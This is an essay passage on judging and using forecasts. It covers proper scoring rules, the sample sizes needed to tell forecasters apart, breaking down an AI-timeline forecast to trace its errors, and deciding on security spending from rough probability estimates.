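The second term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is smallest when p = q. A simpler rule, in which the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, isn't proper because she can lower her expected penalty by exaggerating. If she believes 60%, she expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for stating 60%, but only 0.4 for stating 100%.

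Under the Brier score, a forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.49 if it is yes. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster always gives 70%, which is the true probability, while a rival always gives 50%. Her expected advantage is 0.04 per question, but the difference between their scores on a single question varies by much more than that through luck. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 165 independent questions to have an 80% chance of showing that she is better. *AI 2027* had 15 graded numbers for 2025, and many of them were related.

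Comparing each part of a forecast with what happened can reveal more than a single overall score does. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of AI timelines. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. Over five years, her rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and the actual rate a 243-fold one. She based her figure mainly on progress in an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy gains had already been made, while algorithms for frontier models were improving much faster. Because she had stated the parts separately, critics could trace the error to her choice of task.

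### Acting on a rough forecast

Many people who use forecasts have no time for 165 questions, and they can reasonably say that a rough forecast is better than none. Suppose a company can spend $1 million now on security that would prevent a $10 million loss if AI can do a month of software work by the end of 2027. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of that is above 10%. If one adviser says 20% and another says 60%, perhaps because they define the work differently, both should still recommend the spending. If the security cost $4 million, the threshold would be 40%, and the company would need to find out why the advisers disagree.

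Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a similar approach to superintelligence. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan should work whether the change comes in 2027 or later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experts ranked making forecasts useful for action and checking partly resolved forecasts among the top research priorities. Costa agrees that an expert survey can help with decisions even when its respondents use different criteria.

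This reply justifies acting on a vague forecast, but not trusting the person who made it. The company in the example can buy the security based on two rough guesses. If it plans to ask the same advisers again next year, it should also have them write down what would count as AI doing a month of software work.
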